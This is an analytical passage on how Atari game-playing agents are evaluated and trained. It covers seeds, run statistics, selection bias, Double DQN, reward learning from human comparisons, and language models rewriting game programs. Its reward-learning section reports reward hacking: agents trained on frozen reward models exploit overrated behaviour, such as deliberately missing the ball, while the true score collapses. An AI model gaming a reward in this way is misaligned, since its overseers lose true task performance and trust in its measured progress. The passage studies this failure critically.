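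Nie and colleagues turned sticky actions off because this made their programs' improvement more stable. That is reasonable for comparing two ways of giving feedback to a language model, since both face the same conditions, but it leaves open whether the resulting programs would cope with small disturbances. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues describe, suggests that this could matter. Agents trained in the fixed game scored higher in that game than agents trained with some randomness, but did worse once the game varied.

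The same choice does much less harm to Fu and colleagues' results, because the model in AtariBench begins each run with no record of the previous ones and so cannot build up a sequence of actions by trial and error. The spread between the ten runs must come mainly from the model, which does not always give the same answer to the same input. That spread measures how consistent the model is, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a less predictable game.

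Guo and colleagues' choice supports the strongest conclusion about general skill, because a program can't earn a high hidden score by replaying a sequence of actions that worked in practice. A low hidden score is harder to interpret, because the program may be bad, or it may play well under the practice settings and fail only under the changed ones. Scoring each program under both settings would separate the two explanations. Comparisons between successive versions are safer, since every version is scored under the same hidden settings.

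The studies also differ in frame skip. Weng's programs choose an action on every frame, Fu and colleagues' models on every third frame, and the programs of Nie and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues on every fourth. A program that can react on every frame has an advantage in a game like Breakout, so scores from these studies shouldn't go into one ranking.

### Development seeds and test seeds

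When a game includes randomness, the seed determines the random events in each run. With sticky actions on, for example, it determines the frames on which the previous action repeats. An agent that repeatedly tests its edits on the same few seeds may end up with a program that works well only on those seeds. Researchers therefore use development seeds to choose between versions and separate test seeds to measure the chosen one.

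Zheng and colleagues number their development seeds from 0 and their test seeds from 10,000. The system keeps a new program only if its average score on the development seeds goes up. The test seeds are used only after improvement has ended. The rules also forbid lookup tables indexed by seed, so a program can't store a separate answer for each development game. In one of the four example runs that Zheng and colleagues plot, the program improved a great deal on the development seeds but then did poorly on the test seeds.

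Testing on hidden seeds works only if the seed changes the game. With sticky actions off and a fixed starting state, a program that makes no random choices plays the same game on seed 0 as on seed 10,000, so its score on the hidden seeds would be the same as its score on the known ones.

Some Pong games in *Program Distillation* failed because they ran too long or got stuck in an endless loop. Zheng and colleagues attribute these failures to the environment rather than the programs. They replace the failed seeds by a fixed rule, using 100,000 for the first, 100,001 for the second and so on. In one evaluation, they replaced seeds 10,016, 10,020 and 10,027.

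Fixing the rule in advance prevents anyone from picking favourable replacements, but it may not make the replacements neutral. A Pong game can go on forever if both paddles keep returning the ball along the same path, which depends partly on the program. Different programs also fail on different seeds, so they are tested on slightly different sets of seeds.

This could noticeably change the average. These games end at 11 points, so scores run from −11 to 11. In a test of 30 games, replacing three stuck at 0–0 with three 11–0 wins would raise the average by 1.1 points. A simple alternative is to stop a stuck game at the time limit and count its score then, or to report the average both ways.

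### More games or more runs?

A score can vary for two reasons. One program gets different results in different episodes, and one model produces different programs when the whole improvement loop starts again. If episodes vary with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and finished programs with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, then the average over $R$ independent runs with $E$ episodes each has a standard error of

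$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{R \times E}}.$$

Playing more episodes reduces only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 15 points and $\sigma_e$ is 10. Thirty episodes of a single program give a standard error of 15.1, and three hundred episodes give 15.0. Spreading the thirty episodes over ten separate runs, three per run, reduces the standard error to 5.1.

Researchers need many episodes to measure how good one program is, but many runs to measure how good a model is at improving programs. Runs take far more compute than episodes, so studies tend to have plenty of episodes and few runs. This problem is older than language models. According to Machado and colleagues, the original deep Q-network results came from a single training run.

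Guo and colleagues' Breakout results show how much runs can differ. Without an acceptance gate, the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has a hidden score of 19.1 ± 17.9, where 19.1 is the mean of three runs and 17.9 is the half-range, or half the distance between the best and the worst. The three scores therefore add up to 57.3 and span 35.8 points, so the worst is at most 7.2 and the best is at least 35.8. The same model wrote one program that played above the human reference of 30.5 and another that played quite badly.

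A half-range is a poor margin of error because it uses only the two extreme runs and tends to grow as researchers add more runs, whereas a real margin of error shrinks. Three runs are also too few to estimate the median score reliably. All three fall on the same side of the true median with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so the median lies outside their range one time in four.

For three runs, the standard deviation is at least as large as the half-range. If the scores follow a bell curve, the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends at least 2.48 half-ranges to each side of the mean. For Doubao, that turns 19.1 ± 17.9 into 19.1 ± 44 or more. The lower end is negative, which is impossible in Breakout and a sign that three runs this scattered give very little information about the true mean.

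This matters when Guo and colleagues compare conditions. When a hidden audit decided which edits to keep, Doubao's mean rose to 35.1 ± 26.0. The improvement is 16 points, but its standard error is at least 18, so this comparison alone is almost no evidence that the audit helped. The result for Gemini-3-Flash is clearer. Its mean rose from 7.9 ± 0.8 to 30.0 ± 9.7, and those figures imply that its worst run with the audit beat its best run without one. Even so, if the audit made no difference, all three runs in one condition would beat all three in the other one time in ten.

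### Combining scores from several games

Studies that cover many games usually reduce the scores to one number. The mean depends too heavily on a few enormous scores, and the median ignores how large the other scores are. Many researchers now use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For eight human-normalized scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 28.4, the mean is 4.0, the median is 0.4 and the interquartile mean is 0.5.

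Castro reports it together with a 95 percent interval from a stratified bootstrap, citing a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of everything drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

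The bootstrap is stratified because it resamples runs separately within each game. It works reasonably well when many games contribute a few runs each, but it is unreliable for a single game with three runs, because every resample draws from the same three scores and its average can't fall outside their range.

The interval also accounts only for random variation between runs, not for the choice of games. Castro compared the deep Q-network with Rainbow, a later network that combines several improvements to it, and found that their ranking could change dramatically from one subset of Atari games to another. Castro therefore recommends tuning on one set of games, testing on another and paying more attention to the results for each game.

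Results on individual games also matter in self-improvement research because the interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the results, and those may be the runs in which an agent ruined its own program. An agent that does this in one run out of five could have the same interquartile mean as an agent that never does.

A small difference in a combined score can also be due to chance. Lu and colleagues' method reached an interquartile mean of 0.374, against 0.357 for the standard method. It won on 34 games, lost on 22 and tied on one. If the two methods were equally good and each game were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so the result only weakly favours the new method.

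### Why the best version looks better than it is

An agent that improves a program over many rounds produces many versions, and it is natural to report the best one. Its score will usually be too high. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the winning version appears to be

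$$1.54 \times 3 \approx 4.6$$

points better than it is. With two versions the excess is 1.7 points, with thirty it is 6.1, and with a hundred it is 7.5. More episodes per version help, but slowly: it takes four times as many to halve the excess.

Most of the language models' Breakout programs in Guo and colleagues' study averaged between 5 and 9 points, so an error of 4.6 could make a mediocre version look like a large improvement. Choosing the winner with one set of games and measuring it again with another corrects for this, and Machado and colleagues recommend a second, independent evaluation for the same reason. They also prefer to report the average of the last training episodes instead of the best score during training, since the best score doesn't show whether performance later collapsed.

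Zheng and colleagues follow the same principle when they run the improvement process five times in parallel. For each task, they choose the program with the best development score and report its score on the test seeds, so lucky development scores can't have inflated the result. Choosing among five runs raised the average normalized score over the 27 tasks from 0.718 to 0.746, but took about ten times as many hours of building. Their ranking of models is less certain, because the top three scored 0.728, 0.720 and 0.718 with one run each.

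Selection can also happen between whole runs. In Weng's experiment on 57 games, taking the better input type for each game gives a median human-normalized score of 0.83. Taking the best single run for each game, out of six, raises it to 1.18. The programs from those runs may play that well again under the same settings, so the increase isn't necessarily measurement error. But someone who ran the search once per game should not expect 1.18.

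The same effect complicates claims that an agent has lost a skill. Guo and colleagues measure how far the hidden score falls from its highest point to the final round. In one Breakout comparison without a gate, the fall averaged 6.9 points over four models. Noise accounts for part of any such fall, because the peak is selected as the highest of several noisy measurements. With ten equally good versions and an error of 3 points, the apparent loss would average 4.6 points. Playing the peak version again on new seeds would show how much of the 6.9 points was real.

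## How agents trained by reinforcement learning misjudge their own play

Agents misjudged their own play on Atari long before language models wrote game programs. The deep Q-network chooses each move by predicting how much reward it will bring. In 2015, researchers compared these predictions with the reward the network went on to earn and found that they were too high in all 49 games they tested. Other researchers later trained agents on a learned estimate of what people want to see instead of the game score, and some agents raised that estimate while playing worse.

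### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe the deep Q-network's version, which repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted value, but sometimes acts at random to discover new things. The share of random actions falls from 100 to 10 percent over the first million steps.
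2. It stores each situation, action, reward and next situation in a replay buffer, which holds a million such records.
3. Every four steps, it draws 32 records at random from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights so that its predictions move towards a target.

Training lasts 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, which took about a week on one graphics processor.

The prediction $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then plays as well as it can. The discount is 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away (about seven seconds of play) counts for 37 percent of its value. Because training limits each reward to between −1 and 1, the true value can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, even in games with scores in the thousands. Researchers have to check a prediction against the discounted reward that followed, since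 the game score is on a different scale.

The deep Q-network applies every update without checking whether it improved the agent's play. An inaccurate prediction causes harm by changing which actions the agent chooses and what it learns next.

### Why the predictions come out too high

After an action earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the target for its value is

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a).$$

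The reward comes from the game, but the rest of the target is the network's own estimate of the future reward from $s'$. In the deep Q-network, this estimate comes from an older copy of the network, called the target network, which is updated only every 10,000 steps to keep the targets stable.

Taking the maximum of several noisy value estimates tends to give an overestimate. Suppose that four actions all have a true value of 0, and that each estimate has an independent random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the maximum is always the estimate with the highest error, so its expected value is about 1.03. With two actions the expected maximum is 0.56, and with all 18 joystick actions it is 1.82. The best-scoring of ten equally good program versions looks better than it is for the same reason, but the agent takes a maximum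 in every update.

The errors don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if $m$ actions have equal true values, and the errors add up to zero but have an average square of $C > 0$, the maximum is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

For four actions and $C = 1$, that is 0.58. So a network's value estimates can be correct on average across the actions in a situation while its estimate for the situation itself is too high.

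These errors also build up, because an inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the situation before it. In a simplified case where taking the maximum adds the same bias $b$ at every step, the total bias $B$ satisfies $B = \gamma(B + b)$, which gives

$$B = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma} = 99b$$

for a discount of 0.99. A bias of just 0.01 per step would grow to about 1, as much as the largest reward the agent can receive in a single step.

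Errors in an agent's value estimates differ between actions and situations, so they can make a bad move look better than a good one. Adding the same amount to every estimate would do no harm, because the best action would still rank highest. Some learning methods deliberately overrate little-tried actions to encourage exploration. The bias from taking the maximum of the estimates is less useful for this because it appears after the agent has updated its estimates, and it needn't favour the actions that the agent knows least about.

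### Predicted and achieved values on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the error in a deep Q-network's predictions by comparing them with the rewards it earned. They averaged the network's highest predicted value over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and computed the discounted reward it earned from each situation it visited. If the predictions had been accurate, the two numbers would have matched at the end of training. The predictions were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts.

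In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the network's predictions of its results rose so far that van Hasselt and colleagues had to plot them on a logarithmic scale. The game scores fell as the overestimation began. Anyone who followed only the predictions would have thought the agent was improving rapidly. In Pong, the network slightly overestimated its results but still learned to play optimally.

When van Hasselt and colleagues corrected the part of the target that produces the overestimation and left the other settings alone, training in both games became much more stable. This is better evidence that overestimation caused the harm than the falling scores alone, because training of this kind can be unstable for other reasons.

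### Choosing with one estimate and checking with another

The correction, called double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. In the example with four worthless actions, the method picks the action with the highest estimate in the first set. The second set's error for that action is independent and averages zero, so the expected estimate is 0 instead of 1.03. Researchers do the same when they choose a program on development seeds and measure it on test seeds.

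Van Hasselt and colleagues built this into the deep Q-network without adding another network to train. Their version, Double DQN, chooses the action with the current weights $\theta$ and evaluates it with the target network's weights $\theta^-$:

$$Y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a} Q(s', a; \theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

The table gives average scores for up to five minutes of play.

| Game | Deep Q-network | Double DQN |
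|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 15,150 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 5,204 |
| Road Runner | 18,257 | 48,377 |
| Breakout | 401 | 375 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 3,210 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 3,155 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 7,995 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Double DQN raised the median human-normalized score across the 49 games from 93.5 to 114.7 percent. It scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18, and the same in Montezuma's Revenge. DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games, so overestimation evidently harms play much more in some games than in others. These scores come from the best version of each agent found during training.

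The advantage was larger when each test began from a position in a human expert's game, with a median of 47.5 percent for the deep Q-network and 88.4 percent for Double DQN. These tests allowed up to 30 minutes of play, so their results aren't directly comparable with the five-minute ones.

Double DQN only partly fixes overestimation because its second set of estimates is an old copy of the first and shares many of its errors. Right after each refresh, the two sets are identical, and the method is briefly the same as ordinary Q-learning. A tuned version that refreshed the copy a third as often, along with two other changes, raised the median human-normalized score to 116.7 percent when games began from human starting positions.

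Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated the value of its actions in all 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two sets of estimates on different samples from the replay buffer and uses each set to evaluate actions selected with the other. Compared with Double DQN, it reduced overestimation in 42 games, had a higher average score over training in 47, and had a 31 percent higher interquartile mean.

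More accurate predictions did not always mean better play, however. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two separate networks, the predictions fell further and were often too low. Double estimates can be too low because the first set of estimates sometimes picks an inferior action when the actions differ in value. The separate networks still beat Double DQN, but by 23 percent rather than 31. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the predictions again and made the agent play substantially worse. The two networks no longer learned from each other's experience, which may have hurt play more than the reduction in bias helped.

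### Learning the reward from people

In all these experiments, the game supplied the true reward at each step. Many real tasks have no such score, so in 2017 researchers tried to learn one from human judgments. Atari was a convenient test because they could hide the game score from the agent and use it afterwards to check the result.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used seven Atari games and ran three processes at the same time:

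- The agent plays and learns from the rewards that a second neural network, the reward model, predicts.
- A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's play, each 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or skip the pair.
- The reward model learns to predict these choices.

If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

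$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Equal totals of predicted reward give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices. The researchers blacked out the score display so that the reward model couldn't learn to read it.

People compared 5,500 pairs of clips per game, which took about five hours. For other runs, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more points. With 3,300 of its comparisons, agents did as well, or nearly as well, in Beam Rider and Pong as agents trained on the game score. In Breakout they reached about 20 points, or 50 with more comparisons, and never caught up with agents trained on the score. In the racing game Enduro, training on human judgments worked better than training on the real score. An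 agent seldom passes another car by accident, but people also rewarded it for getting closer to passing one.

#### The agent that would not win at Pong

The reward model needs new comparisons as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

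The early clips probably explain this. They came from an untrained agent, so the reward model was trained on many examples of missed balls and very few of winning shots. It learned only part of what the score measures, and the agent then optimized that part. An endless rally is much better than losing 21–0, so the learned reward taught a real skill, but it couldn't show the agent that it still needed to win points.

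#### Rising predicted reward, falling score

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this weakness more directly in nine games. The agent received recordings of an expert player as well as comparisons. In most runs, a simulated judge made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game.

In one experiment, researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model had developed alongside it. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the plotted runs show the predicted reward climbing while the true score collapses.

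The new agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, a failure known as reward hacking. A reward model is reliable only for situations like those in its training clips. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward will tend to find situations where the prediction is too high, just as taking the maximum of several noisy estimates favours overestimates. Unlike random noise, the errors in a frozen reward model don't average out with more play, so the agent can exploit the same error repeatedly.

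Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only after feedback stopped. When feedback continued, scores sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, until the judge saw clips of the bad behaviour and the reward model learned to penalize it. This is good evidence that fresh feedback helps when the judge can recognize bad play, as the simulated judge always could because it had access to the true score.

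Human judges were less reliable, even with feedback throughout training. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain predicted reward by deliberately missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying carries no penalty in the game score, and the agent became passive. Between 5 and 10 percent of the human labels were also plain mistakes. Simulated errors at that rate hurt performance only slightly in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

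#### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect judge loses information if it only labels which clip is better. Clips worth 11 and 100 points both beat a clip worth 10, and both comparisons produce the same label. The next table shows how much this can hurt performance. All the agents in it had expert recordings, and the learned rewards came from the simulated judge.

| Game | Trained on learned reward | Trained on game score |
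|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Seaquest has the largest gap. The reward model didn't capture how much more a full load of divers is worth than shooting sharks. Ibarz and colleagues had also hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. The agent never learned to surface for air, because the extra shooting time was worth more than the penalty. In Pong, every point counts the same, so comparisons lose little information, and the learned reward even led to a higher score.

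The learned rewards used judgments on less than 1 percent of the agent's steps, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

Later work changed both the source of the feedback and how researchers test it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) criticized the 2017 method for needing thousands of labels and constant supervision, and instead learned rewards from recordings of imperfect play, aiming to let the agent surpass the player. *B-Pref* (2021) turned the method into a benchmark in which the learner has no advance information about the kinds of mistakes its judge makes. The Atari experiments with a perfect simulated judge had left out that difficulty. The more recent agents that write their own tests supply the measure of success themselves.

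### Learning the update rule itself

Researchers created Double DQN by finding a flaw in an update rule and rewriting one term by hand. Later research automated that work. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to serve as the update rule. They trained it only on toy tasks, but agents that learned with it also made real progress on Atari games. An alternative to value estimates emerged in the rule during training.

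The larger successor is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) present in *disco rl* and published in *Nature*. An agent in this system makes some predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance. A second network, the meta-network, reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces the targets that the agent should move towards. It takes the place of the equation for $Y$. The system improves it as follows:

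1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it teaches nothing useful.
2. Many agents, each in its own game, learn from its targets.
3. The system estimates how well the agents play and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have made them play better.
4. It makes that change and continues, replacing old agents with new ones along the way.

When this process ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and new agents can use it to learn from scratch. Changes to the rule depend on the reward that agents earn from the games' own scores, so a rule that produces high predictions but poor play has no advantage.

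The first version, Disco57, learned from the 57 standard Atari games. The second, Disco103, added 46 environments from ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Disco103 matches or beats human-designed rules on Atari, ProcGen and the survival game Crafter. The Atari result is the weakest evidence of a generally better rule, because the system developed the rule on those same games. Disco57's good results on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which it had never encountered, are more convincing, as are both versions' results on Crafter.

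The agents' predictions tracked upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its next moves, among other things. So the discovered rule still relies on the agent making a kind of forecast about itself, though a different one from the human-designed value estimate.

The discovery process took a lot of compute. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) puts Disco57's training at roughly 34 billion steps and Disco103's at 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores. Gaspard also tested Disco103 in a setting that needed much less compute, with small networks that read the console's memory and learned for 4 million steps. The scores are averages over five agents, with sticky actions on.

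| Game | Disco103 | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

In Breakout, the Disco103 agents did no better than random play. The difference in Seaquest is well within the variation between agents, so Q\*bert is the only clear win. This doesn't contradict the published results, which came from large networks that learned from images for up to 200 million steps. But it shows that a rule discovered using a lot of compute may not carry over to small agents with little experience.

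The replay buffer can also distort comparisons between learning rules. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) trained agents on Catch, a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, and then reversed the controls. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than the deep Q-network, leading by 0.52 on a measure of performance after the switch. When both had the same buffer capacity, the deep Q-network led by 0.09. When the deep Q-network also discarded its old records at the switch, its lead grew to 0.32. It had recovered slowly largely because it kept learning from records made before the controls were reversed.

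## How a language model rewrites a game-playing program from its own play

A language model that writes code can improve a game-playing program in about twenty edits, because one edit can replace a whole rule, whereas a deep Q-network improves through millions of small changes to its weights. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model read a record of what the program had done and then rewrote the program, but it never chose a move during play.

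### One pass through the loop

In Pong, one round of the loop goes as follows:

1. The current program plays a rollout, a stretch of play that lasts up to 400 decisions, or about 27 seconds of game time.
2. Software called Trace records what the program observed, which of its functions ran, what they returned and what reward followed. This record is the execution trace.
3. The program also plays a longer evaluation game of about 4,000 decisions, and a script turns the score into a sentence or two of written feedback.
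4. The language model receives the trace, the feedback, the code and a memory of up to five earlier rounds. It rewrites the functions that it has permission to change.
5. The new program plays the next rollout.

Kuang and colleagues ran 20 rounds of editing per game. Each round started from the previous round's edit, even if that edit had made play worse, and they reported the best version afterwards. The feedback came from the real game score rather than the model's own judgment of its progress.

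The starting program for Pong hardly plays at all. It uses the ball's current height as its prediction of where the ball will arrive, then moves the paddle up or down at random. By round 11 the model had written a program that won 21–0. If the ball is at $(x, y)$ and moves by $(dx, dy)$ per step, the new program calculates where it will cross the paddle's line at $x = 140$:

$$y' = y + dy \times \frac{140 - x}{dx}$$

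If the predicted height $y'$ lies beyond a wall, the program reflects it back. The walls are at heights 30 and 190, measured down from the top of the screen. For example, a ball at (80, 150) that moves 4 pixels right and 4 down per step reaches x = 140 in 15 steps, which gives $y' = 210$. This is 20 pixels past the lower wall, so the program corrects the prediction to 170. Over the 11 rounds, the program grew from 49 to 131 lines, and its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, rose from 2 to 16.

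A person can read the resulting program and check whether a strategy works as its comments describe. The best Breakout program, which scored 353, includes code meant to aim the ball at gaps in the wall. While the ball is coming down among the bricks, this code moves the paddle under the nearest gap. Once the ball drops below the bricks, the paddle returns to the predicted landing point, so the earlier move can have little effect on where the ball goes next and probably doesn't explain the score.

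### What the program can see

The model's task depends heavily on the form in which the program receives the game.

| Input | What the program receives in Breakout | What its code must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | a grid of coloured pixels | where the ball and paddle are, how the ball is moving, where to go |
| Console memory | 128 unlabelled numbers | which numbers hold the positions, how the ball is moving, where to go |
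| Object list | named objects with position, size and velocity | where to go |

Kuang and colleagues used object lists from OCAtari (Object-Centric Atari), a wrapper around ALE that extracts the objects at every step. In Pong, the list contains a "Player", a "Ball" and an "Enemy". The names make each object's role clear, and the list includes velocities, so the program doesn't need to compare frames. In Breakout, each row of bricks has an unexplained two-letter code, such as RB for red. The language model is left to work out mostly geometry and tactics.

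Console memory is exact but hard to interpret without knowing what each byte stores. For some games, a tool called AtariARI labels the bytes that hold positions, scores and lives. With those labels, memory provides nearly as much information as an object list.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, measured how much supplying the objects helps. Their benchmark, PlayScriptBench, has 16 browser games, including versions of Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Each of 13 models writes a function that finds the objects in a screenshot, an interface that turns them into useful facts (such as the nearest obstacle), and a controller that plays the game. In the main test, the researchers replace the first two parts with their own correct code, so the score depends only on the controller.

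When the model's own parts were put back, the average score fell from 0.255 to 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 0.600 to 0.052 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, the best model in the main test. Luna's object-finding code scored 0.793 for accuracy, but small mistakes in finding objects caused errors elsewhere. In the game Knife Hit, objects were found with 74 percent accuracy, but the resulting interface was only 3 percent accurate.

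These scores run from 0 for the worst of the 13 models on a game to 1 for the best, so 0.600 does not mean 60 percent of perfect play. In Flappy Bird, even when the correct objects were supplied, no model's controller averaged more than one point, and eight of the 13 averaged zero. Most of the models were smaller or older, and stronger ones may do better. Still, if a model writes a program that plays well from an object list, that is poor evidence that it could write one that works from pixels.

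### What people wrote in advance

People did a good deal of work before the first round, although Kuang and colleagues describe their method as needing minimal human intervention. They divided each program into functions, and this division already reflects a plan for playing the game. In Pong and Breakout, one function predicts the ball's path and another moves the paddle. In Space Invaders, separate functions decide when to shoot and where to move.

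They also wrote detailed notes inside each function. The Pong notes give the positions of the walls and paddles and specify which button to press when the paddle is too high or too low. The Breakout notes list the value of every row of bricks and recommend digging a tunnel so that the ball bounces among the valuable bricks at the top. The starting program for Space Invaders already held fire while a missile was in the air and shot when an alien was roughly overhead. The model widened the range that counted as overhead from 5 pixels to 15 and replaced random movement with code for dodging shots and following the aliens.

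The traces did provide some information that was missing from the notes. In one test, the researchers left the position of Breakout's right wall out of the notes. The trace showed the ball at x = 152 moving right at 6 pixels per step, then at x = 146 moving left at the same speed. The model inferred that the wall was at x = 152 and wrote that into the program.

#### Staged hints

The written feedback also depended on the score. A Pong program that scored zero or below received advice to improve its paddle positioning. Between 0 and 19, the feedback added the number of points still needed, and at 19 or above it included praise for being close to a win.

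The Breakout messages implied that 350 points was a winning score, although the real maximum is 864. They described a program with 50 points as 300 short of winning, and one with 320 as 30 short. Kuang and colleagues set the top threshold low on purpose because each rollout was so short. Their best program scored 353, but its closeness to the threshold may be a coincidence, since they did not try a higher one.

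Feedback can also supply information that the screen doesn't make obvious, such as the need to serve again in Breakout after a missed ball. Fu and colleagues handle this with their text notices about lost lives, while Kuang and colleagues make the serve automatic.

#### Short rollouts against full games

To test their feedback, Kuang and colleagues ran Pong again and gave the model only the reward from the 400-decision rollouts. The best program reached 7 points, compared with 21 when the model also received feedback from a full game.

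Twenty-seven seconds cover only part of a match, so a program can score well in that time and lose points later without the model getting any feedback on those losses. But the better condition added both the full-game score and the staged hints. The Pong hints contain little beyond "improve paddle positioning", so the full-game score probably accounts for most of the improvement. A third condition with the full-game score and no hints would have tested this. The comparison also gives only a single best score for each condition, with no measure of variation between runs.

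#### Dividing the program differently

Nie and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later tested whether the division into functions matters, using machine-learning programs rather than games. In predicting house prices, the model's best program beat 75.6 percent of the entries on a public leaderboard when the model could rewrite one large function, and 54.6 percent when the work was split into several. In predicting which passengers of a fictional spaceship went missing, the order reversed, with 72.7 percent for one function and 86.6 percent for several. Average accuracy on this second task was almost identical, so the reversal rests on the best of five runs. If an engineer picks a good division for Breakout, part of the final score may therefore reflect the engineer's skill rather than the model's.

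### How the programs compare with trained networks

The table gives the scores that Kuang and colleagues report, with training time in brackets. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a network's policy directly in small steps.

| Game | Rewritten program | Deep Q-network | PPO | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
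| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.7 |

The programs needed very little play. Twenty rounds of Pong come to roughly 88,000 decisions, while a standard deep Q-network trains on 50 million. The time saved is less certain, because it depends on how well researchers have optimized the method used for comparison. Kuang and colleagues point out that fast reinforcement learning software running 32 copies of the game at once can score about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes, which beats their program on both score and time.

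The Breakout score of 353, which Kuang and colleagues obtained with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is not directly comparable with 19.1, the best average in Guo and colleagues' experiment without a gate. Kuang and colleagues kept sticky actions off, supplied a detailed plan, showed the model its true score and reported the best of 20 versions. Guo and colleagues scored the final program in a hidden evaluation with changed game dynamics.

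The networks in the table had to learn from images, while the programs received ready-made lists of objects. Nie and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the networks OCAtari objects too, converted into numbers. They ran eight games and measured how long each method took to reach its highest score. The table gives medians over the games, with human-normalized scores in percent.

| Method | Median time to best score | Median best score |
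|---|---|---|
| Rewritten program | 8.3 min | 44.3 |
| PPO | 219.3 min | 108.1 |
| Deep Q-network | 291.6 min | 71.5 |

The programs were about 26 times faster than PPO but reached less than half its score. Their scores also varied widely between games, with the middle half ranging from 3.0 to 100.2. A student had adapted the PPO networks in a few days with little tuning, so more careful work could have made them even stronger. These results suggest that rewriting code can produce a playable policy very quickly in some games but works poorly in others.

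A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, has produced better results outside Atari. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, ran it in a similar loop on 19 tasks, including mazes, robot arms and insulin dosing. In each round the model proposes ten programs, and only the one with the highest true return goes on to the next round. This method matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method on 15 tasks, and on 11 it needed less than a tenth of the practice.

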